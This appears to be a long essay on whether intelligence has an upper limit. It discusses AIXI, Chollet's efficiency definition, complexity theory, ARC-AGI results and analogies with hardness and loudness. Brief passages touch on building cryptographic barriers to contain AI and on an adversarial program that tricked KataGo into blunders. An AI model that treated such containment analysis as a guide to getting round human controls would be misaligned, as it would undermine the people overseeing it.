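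AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this method from predicting to acting. Before each action, it considers every program that could be its environment and discards those that conflict with what it has seen. It gives shorter programs more weight and works out how much reward each course of action would earn in each remaining program. Then it takes the action with the highest weighted average reward. No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI, because Υ is the same average that AIXI maximises. No program can work out K for every environment, so computers can only approximate AIXI.

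Hutter accepts that a maximum seems to rule out an intelligence explosion, but he gives reasons to doubt this. Among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead in Υ might decide which survives or gains power. The formula gives this some support. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits. Going from hopeless to perfect at chess would raise an agent's score by less than 10⁻³⁰¹, so two agents' scores could agree to 300 decimal places even though one always beats the other.

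AIXI's score is also the best average over all possible worlds, which is different from the best performance in ours. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) advises against riding in a car that AIXI drives, because a system that starts with a good deal of knowledge about Earth would do better here.

Nobody knows where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. Hutter sees no good argument for placing people near the top. But he notes that behaviour which once looked irrational has often turned out to be rational given the right goal, so he cannot rule out that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals, though he doubts it.

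Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, reach a firmer conclusion in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They say AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. Their main reason is that people can copy software exactly and give it more speed and memory, which they can't do with brains. This may be a good reason, but it does not come from the formula for Υ.

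### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The choice of machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by only a limited amount. If a 100-bit translator lets one machine run another's programs, the shortest program for any output is at most 100 bits longer on the first machine than on the second. But the weights in Υ are powers of two, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

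Choosing a different machine for Solomonoff induction adds only a limited number of mistakes before the data correct for it. An agent that acts has no such guarantee, because it sees the results of only the actions it takes. If it wrongly expects an action to be harmful, it may avoid that action forever.

Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which AIXI keeps to a poor routine, which can be any routine that earns some reward. The machine gives a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the routine, but never gives any reward again once AIXI departs from it. In one version, AIXI starts out 99 per cent sure that it is in this environment. While it follows the routine, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so no observation can lower the 99 per cent. By AIXI's estimate, departing from the routine has at most a 1 per cent chance of earning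 anything, so it keeps to any routine that earns more than about 1 per cent of the maximum reward. If its task is to predict a series of bits, it might keep using a method that gets one bit in three right, although guessing would get half of them right.

On an ordinary reference machine, an AIXI with such beliefs can score as close as you like to the lowest possible Υ. Leike and Hutter also prove that any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum on some reference machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

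They acknowledge that their machines are deliberately perverse. Legg and Hutter had already warned in 2007 that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. That may be true, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Another remedy, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends, is to make AIXI try actions it does not currently rate as best. This improves the agent but does not repair the measure, because somebody still has to choose the machine that sets the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the principle behind the weights, which is that simpler explanations deserve more belief.

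Dropping the weights doesn't help rank agents if the comparison covers every possible environment. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do at least as well as another in all of them and better in some, because where two agents first act differently, some environment gives the full reward for one action and nothing for the other. This holds even when comparing AIXI with a mouse. But Bostrom's domains of interest don't include environments designed to punish one particular agent.

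The same body of theory can also produce a scale with no maximum. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes a test that uses a language model as the reference machine, so the shortest descriptions are ones that come naturally to people. In one example, the list is Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, and the hidden rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of a problem is the number of bits needed to state the rule, given the list, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply it. Each extra bit doubles the work of searching for the rule. An agent's ability on this scale ranges from zero to infinity because there is always a harder problem. Υ has a maximum because it measures how much of the available reward an agent gets.

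Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models and estimates that it can produce reliable problems up to about 190 bits beyond the strongest of them. Covering that distance by search alone would take about 10⁵⁷ times as much computing, so a model would have to cover it mostly by making better guesses about where to look. The scale does not show how much better those guesses can get.

### Undecidable problems and chaotic systems

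Some limits come from the problem rather than from the mind working on it. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. Either way, H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

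One of AI researcher Toby Walsh's reasons for doubting that AI progress will run away is that some problems are undecidable. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that a superintelligence need not solve them, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

Turing's result also rules out a best possible program for determining whether other programs will stop. If such a program is never wrong, there is always some case it can't decide, and adding the correct answer for that case produces a better program. Improvement can therefore continue forever, though adding one case at a time is very slow. People have also settled a great many cases. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which of the nearly 17 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols eventually stop.

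Chaotic systems, such as the weather, limit prediction in a different way. Small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially, so

length of a useful forecast = doubling time of errors × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error)

If the errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately keeps the forecast useful for about ten more days, and measuring them a million times more accurately adds only about twenty. A more intelligent forecaster would make better use of the same measurements but could not supply information missing from them.

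Controlling a system can be easier than predicting it. Many people can keep a broom upright on their palm by constantly correcting its movements, though nobody can predict which way it will be leaning in a minute. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a hope attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people would predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. The remark comes from a lecture on the weather in about 1950, and people still cannot control the weather. A broom can be controlled because a small push at the right time is enough and the person sees the result immediately.

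### Hard problems

Many problems that a computer could solve in principle would take far too long in practice. In Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, argues that debates about AI should be about this hardness instead of intelligence. He says that no concept in mathematics or computer science matches intelligence closely enough for anyone to prove theorems about it. Υ is a counterexample, since Legg, Hutter and Leike have proved theorems about it. But one of those theorems shows that an agent that does nothing can score near the top, which supports his suspicion that the concept is not yet much use.

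Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has an exact notion of hardness. One of Adams's examples is the travelling salesman, who has to visit every city on a list and return home by the shortest route. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. Deciding whether a route shorter than a given length exists is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds an answer quickly, and such a method would also solve thousands of other problems. Nearly all experts believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

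Adams concludes that hard problems will limit a superintelligence just as they limit people. He also recommends using hard problems to build barriers against AI, as cryptographers do against eavesdroppers.

Gwern's essay answers similar arguments by Naam and by the technologist Nathan Myhrvold. He breaks them into steps:

1. Most of the problems that an intelligent agent has to solve are hard in this sense.
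2. Hard problems can only be solved when they are small.
3. So the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small effects in the long run.

Gwern thinks each of these steps is doubtful or false. The first fails because complexity theory usually concerns exact answers in the worst case, whereas people usually face ordinary cases and can accept a good approximation. Computers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest, which is less than 500 metres extra for every 1,000 kilometres.

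An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way follows barcodes on the floor. On the third step, complexity theory describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger and ignores how fast a particular machine does it, so two agents can face the same growth even if one is thousands of times faster. Against the fourth and fifth steps, Gwern argues that small advantages add up. A player who wins 94 per cent of single games wins 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

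Chess is the clearest example of superhuman performance at a hard problem. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to play perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. Their proof relies on no unproved hypothesis, so this limit applies to any mind. Chess programs still beat every human player, because they only have to make fewer mistakes than their opponents to win.

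Adams has a stronger argument about cryptography, where approximation is useless. A key with 99 per cent of its digits right doesn't decrypt anything. Cryptographers also choose problems that seem to be hard in nearly every case, not just in the worst one. But Gwern lists many ways the US National Security Agency gets around good encryption, such as stealing keys and intercepting computers in the post. A barrier made of hard problems would also need locks, hardware and staff, and complexity theory can't guarantee that those are secure.

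Complexity theory also relies on guesses about what nobody will ever discover, and one of them may have just been disproved. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no choices can meet a list of simple conditions. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the worst-case time any method needs to solve it grows exponentially with the number of choices. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that one of their AI models had disproved the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed it, are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it.

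Four hundred yes-or-no choices can be combined in about 10¹²⁰ ways, but a method that needed 2^√n steps for n choices would take only about a million steps. The new methods may be much slower than that, and they could disprove the hypothesis without being useful in practice. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that the result would not directly break existing encryption. The result would also leave open whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. But it would weaken Adams's claim that results about hardness hold however clever the solver is. That is true of theorems, but a hypothesis about hardness can fail when a person or machine finds a better method.

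Not all of Gwern's examples favour superintelligence. If existing programs can plan a route to within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest, even an unlimited mind could shorten it by no more than that. There is little room for improvement wherever good approximations are easy to find. Gwern replies that a shipping company could gain a major advantage by removing the last one or two per cent of planning inefficiency, because its profits are only a few per cent of its revenue. This may be true of shipping, but it has to be shown separately for each field.

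Nobody knows the shortest route through those 1,904,711 places, but mathematicians can say how close the best known route must be because they have proved that no route can be shorter than a certain length. The proofs that chess has a perfect strategy and that Υ has a maximum do not show how close people come to either. In the case of Υ, nobody has measured a human's score, and the result would depend on the reference machine. To show that people are already close to the limit of general intelligence, somebody would have to find a bound that no mind can beat and a way to measure people against it.

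## Roundness: the argument that human intelligence is already near its ceiling

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that intelligence has a best possible value and that clever people are already close to it. He created Keras, a widely used programming library for machine learning, and designed the ARC-AGI tests, which give AI systems unfamiliar puzzles. In March 2026 he published two posts, which Noah Smith quotes on his economics blog Noahpinion. In the first, Chollet rejects the picture of intelligence as "some kind of unbounded scalar stat, like height", and the idea of an AI with an IQ of 10,000. He regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper limit. Raising it, he writes, is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and a ball that is already very round can't be made much rounder.

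Roundness does have a ceiling. One measure of it divides the surface area of a perfect ball by the surface area of an object with the same volume, so the highest possible score is 1. A cube scores 0.81 and a football made of flat pentagons and hexagons scores 0.97. The football is 0.16 rounder than the cube, but a perfect ball is only 0.03 rounder than the football.

In the second post Chollet concedes that smart people are not quite at the limit individually. He also expects machines to have other advantages, such as faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these from external tools. His argument has five premises:

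1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a mind converts experience into skill.
2. This efficiency has a maximum.
3. Close to the maximum, further improvement makes little difference.
4. Smart people are already close to it.
5. People can get most of the other advantages of machines by using tools.

If all five claims are true, machines will never be as far above people with good tools as people are above mice. Kelly asked on The Technium why people could not already be at the maximum, but unlike Chollet, he did not explain what is being maximised.

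### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

The first premise comes from Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which looks for a definition that allows comparisons between AI systems and with people. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, a page by the foundation that runs his tests, puts the question more simply as "how quickly can you learn new skills?" Leaving out some weights, each task that a system masters contributes

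generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system was trained on. Prior knowledge is the useful information the system started with, and experience is the information it received while learning. Suppose two students pass the same Portuguese exam, one after 50 lessons and the other after 200. The first is more intelligent by this measure, unless she needed fewer lessons because she already spoke Spanish.

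Chollet uses the definition to separate intelligence from skill. His textbook Deep Learning with Python compares a trained model to a static database, which can store and retrieve information but can't adapt to anything new. A program that needed millions of games to become excellent at chess can therefore have almost no intelligence in his sense.

The distinction is useful, but Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, which is skill. A system can be highly skilled and still learn inefficiently, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. Yudkowsky cites it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers an earlier essay by Chollet. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and reached a level far above any human player in three days. In that time it played about 4.9 million games against itself, while a professional who played ten games a day for fifty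 years would play about 180,000. It almost certainly learned less from each game than a professional does, so Chollet's ratio would rank it below people even though it would win every game against them.

A limit on how efficiently a system turns experience into skill therefore doesn't limit how skilled it can become. If skill were simply efficiency multiplied by experience, a machine at 1 per cent of the best possible efficiency could match a person at 99 per cent by having 99 times the experience. Real learning has diminishing returns, and in some fields nobody can supply that much experience. But a thousand copies of a program could each practise a different job and then pool what they learn.

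In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agrees with only parts of Chollet's earlier essay. He accepts that people who changed history usually needed more than intelligence, but argues that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than ours. Smith agrees, and compares being able to build more minds to discovering how to make more land in any city. Neither argument requires a machine that learns more efficiently than a person.

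Chollet could accept all this and say that such machines would have more resources rather than more intelligence. He would be right by his definition, but that definition would no longer rule out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### How close people are to the optimum

Conversion ratios often have a maximum. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, limit the share of heat that a steam engine can convert into work at given temperatures. The first practical steam engines converted about 1 per cent or less of the energy in their fuel, and the best gas-fired power stations now convert more than 60 per cent. An engineer who knew only that a limit existed could not have told whether the early engines were close to it.

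In simple problems, one can calculate how efficiently it is possible to learn. Suppose someone must find a number between 1 and 1,000 by asking yes-or-no questions. Nine answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities, so no method can guarantee success in fewer than ten questions. A person who halves the range each time never needs more than ten, and a superintelligence could not improve on that guarantee.

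Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that weighs every program that fits the data, is the usual candidate for the optimum in general learning. Replying to Chollet in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the programmer Alex Towell names it as the optimum and grants that people come close to it. But on some problems people fall far short. A modern cipher can turn a short key into a long stream of digits that looks random. Because a fairly short program produces the stream, Solomonoff induction would learn to predict it almost perfectly, probably after some thousands of digits. People can't predict it any better than chance, which is why encryption works.

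Solomonoff induction requires unlimited computation, so Chollet may instead mean the best efficiency a physically possible mind could achieve. That standard is more reasonable, but nobody has calculated it.

The usual evidence for the fourth premise is that people need much less data than machines. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while developers train large language models on more than ten trillion. Part of the gap may come from what evolution has built into the child's brain, and from the child seeing and touching what people talk about. Even if the whole gap reflects better learning, it only shows that people learn better than today's machines, not that they are close to the best learning possible.

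Differences among people suggest that most of them are not near the limit. If a clever student needs half as many lessons as an average one to learn the same thing, and both started with the same knowledge, the average student learns at no more than half the best possible efficiency. This does not contradict Chollet's claim, which is about smart people, but bringing everyone up to that level would then be a large improvement.

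Smith offers more casual evidence for a similar view. He suggests on Noahpinion that people may be close to the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data and forming judgments. This would explain why the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but only fairly smart when he recommends a film, and why chatbots have improved faster at mathematics than at conversation. Another explanation is that listeners would find it hard to notice that one adviser was much better than another, because a recommendation can't be marked right or wrong by an agreed standard, as a proof can.

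The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, reach a similar conclusion by considering how predictable events are. They argue that many events are so random that trained people already predict them almost as well as possible, and they expect AI to forecast elections no better than trained people do. But randomness varies between fields, so the argument could hold for elections without holding for protein chemistry.

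### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

Chollet's own tests might offer better evidence. In the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule, such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker sees a new first grid and has to draw the second exactly. The puzzles require very little knowledge, so a good score should reflect learning from a handful of examples.

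Towell reports that people score about 85 per cent. Solim LeGris and colleagues (2024) found lower averages in a larger study, 76 per cent on the easier public set and 64 per cent on the harder one. Nearly every puzzle was solvable by somebody, but a typical person made many mistakes.

Language models without extended reasoning scored below 10 per cent for years, even as developers made them much larger. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 per cent at 52 cents per puzzle. Towell's remark that AI systems score significantly lower than people is therefore out of date for this test.

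ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, when the best models scored only a few per cent. A year later, according to Summify's summary of an episode of the podcast Lightcone, Chollet said AI systems had largely mastered it, but mainly because developers had trained them on tasks where a computer can check the answer. He thought this had made them more useful but not necessarily more intelligent.

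ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can complete all the games, and an AI's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages the model's working text.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
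|---|---|---|
| March, with a revision in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports the two September results and treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Both results came out on the same day, so the difference between them does not reflect progress over time.

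None of these scores measures how far a mind is from the optimum. ARC Prize keeps only puzzles and games that people can solve, so people score near the top by design. On ARC-AGI-3, human players also set the standard for efficiency, so matching them doesn't show how few actions the best possible player would need. The results would be the same whether clever people were at 50 or 99 per cent of the optimum.

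The scores also leave out most of the denominator in Chollet's ratio, so a system that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles can get the same score as one that has never seen such a puzzle. In a 2025 comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Chollet describes ARC-AGI-1 as the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He considers failure very informative, but thinks a pass shows rather little about how intelligent a system is or how close it is to human intelligence.

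In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil describes a test that he and colleagues at King's College London built to compare language models with an ideal system that predicts everything that is not random. He contrasts it with ARC, which is based on what people can do. A test of this kind is closer to what the fourth premise requires, because it could place both people and machines below an optimum.

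Chollet thinks today's machines are still below the human level of efficiency. On the podcast he described deep learning as far from optimal and predicted artificial general intelligence by about 2030. His company, Ndea, is trying to replace large neural networks with the shortest programs that explain the data. So he expects machines to catch up with people, but disagrees with Bostrom about how much further they can go.

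### The range of problems

The best possible efficiency also depends on what there is to learn. In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet used the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that no intelligence is truly general. According to the theorem, every problem-solving method does equally well on average across all possible problems.

For example, ten coin tosses can come out in 1,024 ways. Each sequence of nine tosses can be followed by either heads or tails, so any rule that predicts the tenth toss from the first nine is right in exactly 512 of the 1,024 cases, even if the rule is to bet against every pattern.

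Towell uses the theorem to argue against Chollet's ball analogy. He says it guarantees that human intelligence, which is round where evolution tested it, is flat everywhere else. That doesn't follow. The theorem implies that whatever a method gains on some problems it loses on others, but those others may all be patternless problems that nobody will ever meet.

Yudkowsky had already made this reply to Chollet in 2017. In a world where every sequence is equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another. The real world has patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. One of his examples is Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the next toss of a coin from M heads and N tails so far:

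probability of heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

For example, after four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a probability of five in six. One can measure how close the rule comes to the optimum by giving a predictor log₂(1 / p) penalty points for each toss, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The table compares four predictors on two series of 300 tosses. The first series comes from a bent coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, and the second repeats heads, tails, tails a hundred times. The pattern-finder starts by giving equal weight to the possibility that the series comes from a coin of unknown bias and the possibility that the same three tosses repeat forever. It uses Laplace's rule under the first possibility and initially treats all eight possible triples as equally likely under the second. It then shifts its weight towards whichever possibility predicts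 the tosses better.

| Predictor | Penalty, bent coin | Penalty, repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives heads 50 per cent | 300 | 300 |
| Always gives heads 73 per cent | 252 | 423 |
| Laplace's rule | 256 | 279 |
| Pattern-finder | 257 | 4 |

If bent coins were the only problems, Laplace's rule would be near-optimal, like a ball that is already very round. It does less than 2 per cent worse than a predictor that knew the coin's bias from the start, so no cleverer method could improve on it much. On the repeating pattern, however, its penalty is about 70 times the pattern-finder's. How close the rule is to optimal therefore depends on the range of problems it is tested on.

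People may be in the same situation. Yudkowsky points out that the human mind works on the Moon, which no ancestor ever visited, because the same regularities hold there as on Earth. People clearly handle a very wide range of problems well, but that range could still be narrow compared with what science will eventually cover. Chollet's 2019 definition already refers to a range of tasks, so he could specify which tasks he means. Until he does, "close to the optimum" could be accurate for people's learning on everyday problems but badly wrong for fusion reactors.

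### Notebooks and working memory

Chollet's last premise is that advantages such as a large memory do not count as intelligence. He argues that a person with a notebook can store as much as a machine with a large memory, though more slowly. Towell calls this the weakest part of the argument. He says the human bottleneck is the number of things a person can consider together, not storage, and he puts that number at seven, plus or minus two. Someone who writes down 500 variables must still think about them a few at a time, so Towell claims that they will not see patterns involving all of them.

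The figure of seven comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Many later researchers have put the limit closer to four, but what counts as one item depends on what a person knows. In a 1980 study by Anders Ericsson and colleagues, a student practised for well over a year and increased the number of random digits he could repeat from 7 to about 79. He did it mainly by grouping the digits into running times, which he already knew well.

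Grouping can also reveal a pattern too large for working memory. Imagine a lamp with twenty switches that is lit whenever an odd number of them are on. Knowing the positions of any seven switches doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is lit. But a person who counts the switches that are on, instead of tracking all twenty separately, will soon see that the lamp is lit for one, three and five and dark for two and four. Towell is wrong that such patterns must stay invisible, though not every large pattern can be summarized so simply.

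His main example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically several hundred, that folds into a shape that determines what the protein does. Researchers tried for decades to predict these shapes, with limited success. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted many of them about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. Towell says AlphaFold succeeded because it considers the whole network of interactions at once, whereas people could only split the network into small pieces and lose the pattern.

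The result is real, but the explanation is doubtful. AlphaFold does hold information about every pair of amino acids in the chain. It works out the shape by repeatedly updating its information about each pair from other pairs that share an amino acid with it, so its basic steps involve three amino acids at a time. A person with enough paper could carry out the same steps, though it would take far longer than a lifetime. The machine's advantage here is therefore that it can carry out an enormous number of small steps, not that it can hold a single thought too large for a human mind. AlphaFold also learned from well over 100,000 protein shapes that people had already worked out in laboratories.

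Chollet can reply that AlphaFold is itself an external tool, which biologists use to learn the shapes of proteins they could not have predicted before. But if a program that does the reasoning counts as a tool, his last premise becomes trivial, because people could use a superintelligence as a tool too. The premise is interesting only if it is limited to tools like notebooks and calculators, which leave the understanding to the person. AlphaFold is then a counterexample, since nobody predicts protein shapes as well with those tools.

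Smith argues more broadly that some regularities may be too diffuse for a person to notice or to explain to a colleague. He calls them "cloud laws" on Noahpinion and gives human language as an example. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer talk, and language models learned to do it without anyone writing such rules down. If fields like economics or the physics of turbulence contain similar regularities, larger teams with more notebooks would not find them, because the members would have to put what they noticed into words. Language only partly supports this argument, because children learn to speak, which shows that people can absorb its regularities even though they can't state them.

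### Small gains near a ceiling

Even a very round ball may not be round enough for its purpose. Smith mentions the mirrors Zeiss makes for machines that print computer chips. If one of them were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. An ordinary bathroom mirror is already quite close to the maximum possible smoothness, but it would be useless in a chip factory.

Long tasks that a single mistake ruins have the same property. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ, and the length at which it succeeds half the time is

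n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

| Reliability per step | Steps at which half of all attempts succeed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the longest manageable task ten times longer, so Chollet's third premise is false as a general rule.

The calculation assumes that nobody can correct a mistake. If a colleague catches nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm, a worker who gets 99 per cent of steps right can also complete 693-step tasks half the time. Pilots and surgeons use checklists to catch mistakes in the same way. Here the example supports Chollet's view that people can make up for their limits with tools and organisation.

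His ratio also measures how fast a mind learns, not how reliably it works, and near the maximum the gain in speed is small. A learner at 90 per cent of the best possible efficiency needs about eleven examples where a perfect one needs ten. The difference grows only if what the learner knows helps it to learn more. Suppose one laboratory's knowledge grows by 50 per cent a year, and the knowledge of a rival that learns a tenth more efficiently grows by 55 per cent. After fifty years the rival knows about five times as much. Its lead would stay at about a tenth if knowledge did not speed up further learning.

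## Hardness, loudness and sharpness: what other comparisons assume

Chollet's ball and Legg's crane lead to opposite forecasts because ordinary balls are already close to perfectly round, while people are nowhere near the limit of strength. Some other attributes behave like neither roundness nor strength. Hardness, loudness and sharpness all have limits, but getting closer to the limit is worth much more in some cases than in others.

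### Hardness

In 1812 the German mineralogist Friedrich Mohs ranked ten minerals by which of them scratch which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Garnet scratches quartz, at 7, and topaz, at 8, scratches garnet, so garnet belongs between them. (This hardness has nothing to do with the kind Adams writes about on Pebblebed, which is how much computation a problem requires.)

*Abstracting Some Aspects* (2014), a text on mental measurement, uses hardness as an analogy for cognitive traits. Scratch tests rank minerals but don't show how much harder one is than another, because diamond always scratches corundum and corundum always scratches topaz, however large the difference. Other tests do measure the differences, but their results conflict. The table compares the text's relative hardness figures with the scale of the Austrian geologist August Rosiwal, who measured how much material scratching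 removes. Both set quartz at 100.

| Mineral | Mohs number | Relative hardness | Rosiwal's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz | 7 | 100 | 100 |
| Topaz | 8 | 200 | 175 |
| Corundum | 9 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Diamond | 10 | 1,500 | 140,000 |

Diamond is one step above corundum on the Mohs scale, but it is nearly four times as hard by one measure and 140 times as hard by another. Engineers usually measure hardness by pressing a hard tip into a material and dividing the force by the area of the dent. This gives about 20 gigapascals for corundum and 80 to 120 for diamond.

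A change in conditions can even reverse which of two materials is harder. *Myths about new ultrahard phases* (Brazhkin and Solozhenko, 2018) reports that at about 1,100 °C diamond's hardness falls to 15–20 GPa, which makes it softer than silicon carbide, at about 25 GPa. The paper also describes how dent tests go wrong. Rubber springs back and leaves no dent, so the formula gives it infinite hardness. If the sample is about as hard as the diamond tip, the tip deforms too, and the result can be several times too high. People who write tests for machines that know more than they do may have a similar problem.

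Diamond is close to the limit of hardness, and physicists can explain why. A material is hard if it takes a great force to make its atoms slide past one another. That force depends mainly on how densely the material packs the electrons that bond its atoms. Carbon atoms are small and have four bonding electrons each, and diamond packs more of these electrons into a given volume than any other known material. Brazhkin and Solozhenko therefore reject reports of carbon materials several times harder than diamond. They accept that diamond made of tiny grains can be 10 to 40 per cent harder, because the boundaries between grains stop defects from moving.

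If intelligence were like hardness, a ranking of minds would not show how far intelligence could exceed the human level. Someone who had never seen diamond could know that topaz is twice as hard as quartz and corundum twice as hard as topaz. They could not predict from this that the next mineral would be nearly four times as hard as corundum, or that almost nothing would be harder still.

Greater hardness also stops being useful fairly soon. A cutting tool should be harder than the material it cuts, or at least not much softer. Beyond that, Brazhkin and Solozhenko say, the tool's resistance to cracking, wear and heat matters much more.

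Substances can be fully ordered by hardness only if scratching never forms a cycle. *Abstracting Some Aspects* notes that if a substance ever scratched topaz but was itself scratched by quartz, which is softer than topaz, everybody would be "back to the drawing board". Something similar has happened in Go. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that usually beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, by luring it into blunders. Human amateurs could beat the new program, although they had no chance against KataGo. No single scale of ratings can describe all three players correctly, even within Go.

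### Loudness

Kelly uses loudness to ridicule the ladder. On The Technium he writes that people who draw Bostrom's line treat intelligence almost as if it were a sound level in decibels, which can keep rising until it becomes "a roar". He prefers to compare minds to symphonies, which also differ in pitch, melody and tempo. This repeats his objection to a single scale, but the comparison with loudness also raises the question of how much each step up the ladder takes to achieve.

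Decibels are logarithmic:

level in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(intensity / reference intensity)

The decibel scale's reference level is roughly the faintest sound a person can hear, and each extra 10 decibels multiplies the intensity by ten. But a sound 10 decibels higher seems only about twice as loud. In 1936 S. S. Stevens, who later classified the scales of measurement, proposed a unit for perceived loudness. Loudness measured in this unit rises roughly with the 0.3 power of intensity. Ten violins sound about twice as loud as one, and it would take about 10,000 to sound sixteen times as loud.

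*How smart could an A.I. be?* (2024) describes a common notion that intelligence is a kind of horsepower for thinking. Horsepower has the same drawback, because a car's top speed doesn't rise in proportion to its power. At high speed, the power needed to overcome air resistance rises with the cube of the speed, so doubling a car's top speed takes about eight times the power.

Kelly quotes a similar remark about AI by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who told him that each additional level of ability requires an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. Kelly concluded that the effort was growing rapidly while the results rose one level at a time. Kurzweil did not see this as an obstacle, because he thought the effort was in fact growing exponentially, and he kept to his forecast of human-level AI by 2029.

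Whether AI progress resembles loudness depends on how one measures the results. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days, or grown about sevenfold each year. If it rose with the 0.3 power of the resources that go into AI, those resources would have had to grow more than 600-fold each year, and they have grown far more slowly. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, rise by a steady 14 points a year while developers' resources multiply, which looks like the decibel scale.

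Loudness also has a ceiling of an unusual kind. A sound wave raises and lowers the air pressure in turn. The pressure can rise a long way, but it cannot fall below zero, which is a vacuum. Normal air pressure is 101,325 pascals, and decibels count from 0.00002 pascals, so the largest wave that can swing equally in both directions has a level of

20 × log₁₀(101,325 / 0.00002) ≈ 194 decibels

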